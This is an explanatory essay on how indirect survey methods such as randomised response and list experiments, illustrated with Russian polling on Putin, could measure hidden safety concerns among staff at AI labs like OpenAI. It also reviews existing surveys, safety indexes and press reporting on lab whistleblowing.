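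A survey with a low response rate could be of little use. Suppose 900 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees answer and 540 of them, or 60 percent, say they are afraid to raise concerns. The true share across the company could be anywhere from 12 percent, if nobody else is afraid, to 92 percent, if everyone who didn't answer is. Nearly everyone signed the November 2023 letter, but its weakness was that they did so in front of colleagues.

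A survey's questions matter as much as its privacy. Employees who are asked whether the culture is good may want to defend a company whose shares they own. It would be better to ask about events, such as whether an employee had kept quiet about a risk in the past year, or what her manager did the last time she raised one. She might still worry that an embarrassing result would hurt the share price, but an account of a specific event is harder to slant in the company's favour than a general verdict.

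Outsiders should also report results by team, since safety researchers and sales staff see different things. But if all four members of a small team say they don't trust their manager, publishing the team's result reveals everyone's answer. The usual remedy is to combine small teams, which can hide the differences the survey was meant to find.

Settling whether a culture is sound takes more than a survey of opinions. Someone would need to check what staff said against records of the warnings they gave and what the company did about them, much as investigators did at Uber.

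### Randomised response

Some people won't trust any promise of anonymity. Survey methods known as indirect questioning estimate a group's true opinion without revealing any one person's answer, so respondents don't have to trust whoever collects the forms.

In one such method, randomised response, each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they say yes whatever they think. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. Suppose 85 percent say yes when asked whether they wanted Altman back. About 50 percent said yes because their coins landed heads. The other 35 percent came from the half who answered truthfully. Since 35 is 70 percent of 50, true support is about 70 percent.

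At OpenAI, this version would have exposed the people it needed to protect, because anyone who said no must have flipped tails and not wanted Altman back. Asking whether people preferred that Altman stay away would have been safer. If 30 percent did, about 65 percent should say yes, 50 percent because of the coin and 15 percent because they flipped tails and answered truthfully. A manager who overheard someone say yes would then know only that there was a 46 percent chance that the person had opposed Altman's return.

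The coin also makes the result less precise. Even if all 770 employees took part, the estimate could easily be six points too high or too low. For a team of 30, the margin would be about 30 points, so the method is of little use for comparing small teams. It also fails if people ignore the coin. An employee whose coin lands heads may not want to say yes to a disloyal statement, even when everyone knows the coin could be the reason, and each such refusal makes opposition look rarer than it is.

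### List experiments on support for Putin

Political scientists have used another indirect method, the list experiment, to find out whether Russians really support Vladimir Putin. Russians who oppose him can face much worse than an awkward conversation with a colleague, so these studies give some idea of how far public support can exceed private support.

In January 2015, 86 percent of respondents in a national survey said they supported Putin's activities. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues tested that figure in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2015) by dividing respondents at random into two groups. They showed one group a list of three other Russian politicians and asked each person how many they supported, but not which ones. The other group saw the same list with Putin's name added.

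People who saw three names supported 1.11 on average, and people who saw four, including Putin, supported 1.92. The groups were otherwise alike, so the difference of 0.81 had to come from support for Putin, which implies that 81 percent supported him. A list of past Soviet and Russian leaders gave 79 percent. Both figures were close enough to the result of the direct question that most of his support seemed genuine.

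A list doesn't hide everyone's view of Putin. A person who supports none of the four has to answer "none", which reveals that she doesn't support him. Frightened people might say "one" instead. The researchers calculated that if everybody who said "one" had really meant "none", Putin's support in January would have been only 44 to 47 percent. They thought this implausible, because it would mean that nobody supported exactly one of the four.

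When the same team repeated the experiments, the gap was much wider. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that in 2020 and 2021 the lists put Putin's support 9 to 23 points lower than direct questioning did. In two of those surveys, one list put it at 40 percent. Taken at face value, that would mean Putin had lost his majority and many Russians were hiding that they didn't support him.

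The researchers also ran the experiment with Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, in Putin's place. Few Russians had any reason to lie about Castro, so the list and the direct question should have produced the same result.

| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, from lists | Castro, asked directly | Castro, from lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 56% | 34% |
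| June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 54% | 23–40% |

Castro's support fell by about as much as Putin's. Tests with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and a Communist candidate, Pavel Grudinin, also produced large gaps. The most likely explanation is that people undercount when a list is longer, which the researchers call artificial deflation. But a list of personal characteristics they tested in 2015 gave the correct share of people over 55, so the problem may be limited to some kinds of question.

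The opposition politician Alexei Navalny was an exception. In 2021 about a fifth of respondents said directly that they supported him, and two of the three list estimates were slightly higher. If longer lists make people undercount, his true support may have been well above what Russians admitted when asked directly. The researchers concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as he appeared in polls, but could not be sure.

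If most of OpenAI's staff did not want Altman back, private support for his return must have been at least 47 points below the signature rate. The largest such gap in any of the Putin experiments was 29 points, and much of that probably came from an error in the method. A hidden majority against Altman therefore seems unlikely.

The comparison has limits, because Russians answered an interviewer and their neighbours couldn't look up what they had said. In March 2021 more than a third of them did not say they supported Putin, whereas only 3 percent of OpenAI's staff did not sign the letter. The penalty for dissent was far milder at OpenAI, but staff members' choices were much more visible to the people around them.

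Seeing other people's support can also change someone's mind. In experiments within four Russian surveys, the share of respondents who supported Putin changed when they were given information about his popularity, and list experiments suggested that the change was genuine. An undecided OpenAI employee who saw 500 names on Monday morning could likewise have concluded that Altman deserved her support and signed sincerely.

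A researcher could run a list experiment at a lab. Half the staff would see three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and the other half would see the same three plus "I have kept quiet about a safety concern". Everyone would report only how many of the statements were true of them. If the averages were 1.4 and 1.7, the estimate would be that about 30 percent of the staff had kept quiet. But a list experiment on support for Putin in January 2015, with about 1,600 respondents, had a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. At a company of 770, the margin would be about 15 points even if everyone answered. To check for undercounting, the researcher should also run a second list with a statement that nobody minds admitting.

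### Has anyone surveyed the labs' staff?

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to both measure safety culture among staff at a frontier lab (one that builds the most advanced AI models) and report a response rate. If the labs have surveyed their own employees about this, they don't appear to have released the results.

The closest thing to a better measure of opinion is a survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works to improve protections for AI employees. It is open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The questions cover the concerns that employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how companies evaluate the concerns they hear. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public.

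AIWI recommends that people answer on a personal device and a private network. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only someone inside a lab could answer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might put off a cautious employee. Every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. Even a good response would therefore show little about OpenAI in particular.

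Outsiders who approach lab employees can also meet resistance. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says an AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. The company may have objected to the campaigning rather than the question, but the letter could still deter other researchers.

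A survey published in October 2026 had more dramatic results. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the "AI workers" surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity.

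These are the same pressures OpenAI's staff faced in November 2023, but the figures are weak evidence about the frontier labs. "AI workers" could include people at thousands of companies. The question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so the 82 percent would include someone who once kept quiet about a colleague's inflated sales claim.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known grades for AI companies' safety practices. The grades draw partly on a survey of the companies, not their employees. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies had submitted responses for that winter's grades, and that reviewers had considered those responses alongside public material.

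Outsiders can check a company's policies much more easily than its culture. Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI, which lists telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture. A company could do this even if its workers were too frightened to use the policy. The recommendations for Meta in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reflect this difficulty, since they include both stronger whistleblower protections and a culture that matches the written policy.

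Outsiders otherwise learn about staff opinion mainly from interviews. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading labs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who feared that AI was outpacing people's ability to control it. Interviews can reveal detailed concerns that nobody thought to put in a survey, but people who talk to reporters are not a random sample. Two dozen people would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's staff alone.

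Some employees have clearly voiced stronger concerns in private than in public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) also reports that a dozen employees across the leading labs described similar conversations in encrypted chats and at private dinners. A reporter can establish that these conversations happened, but only a survey could show how many of the labs' thousands of employees share the concerns.
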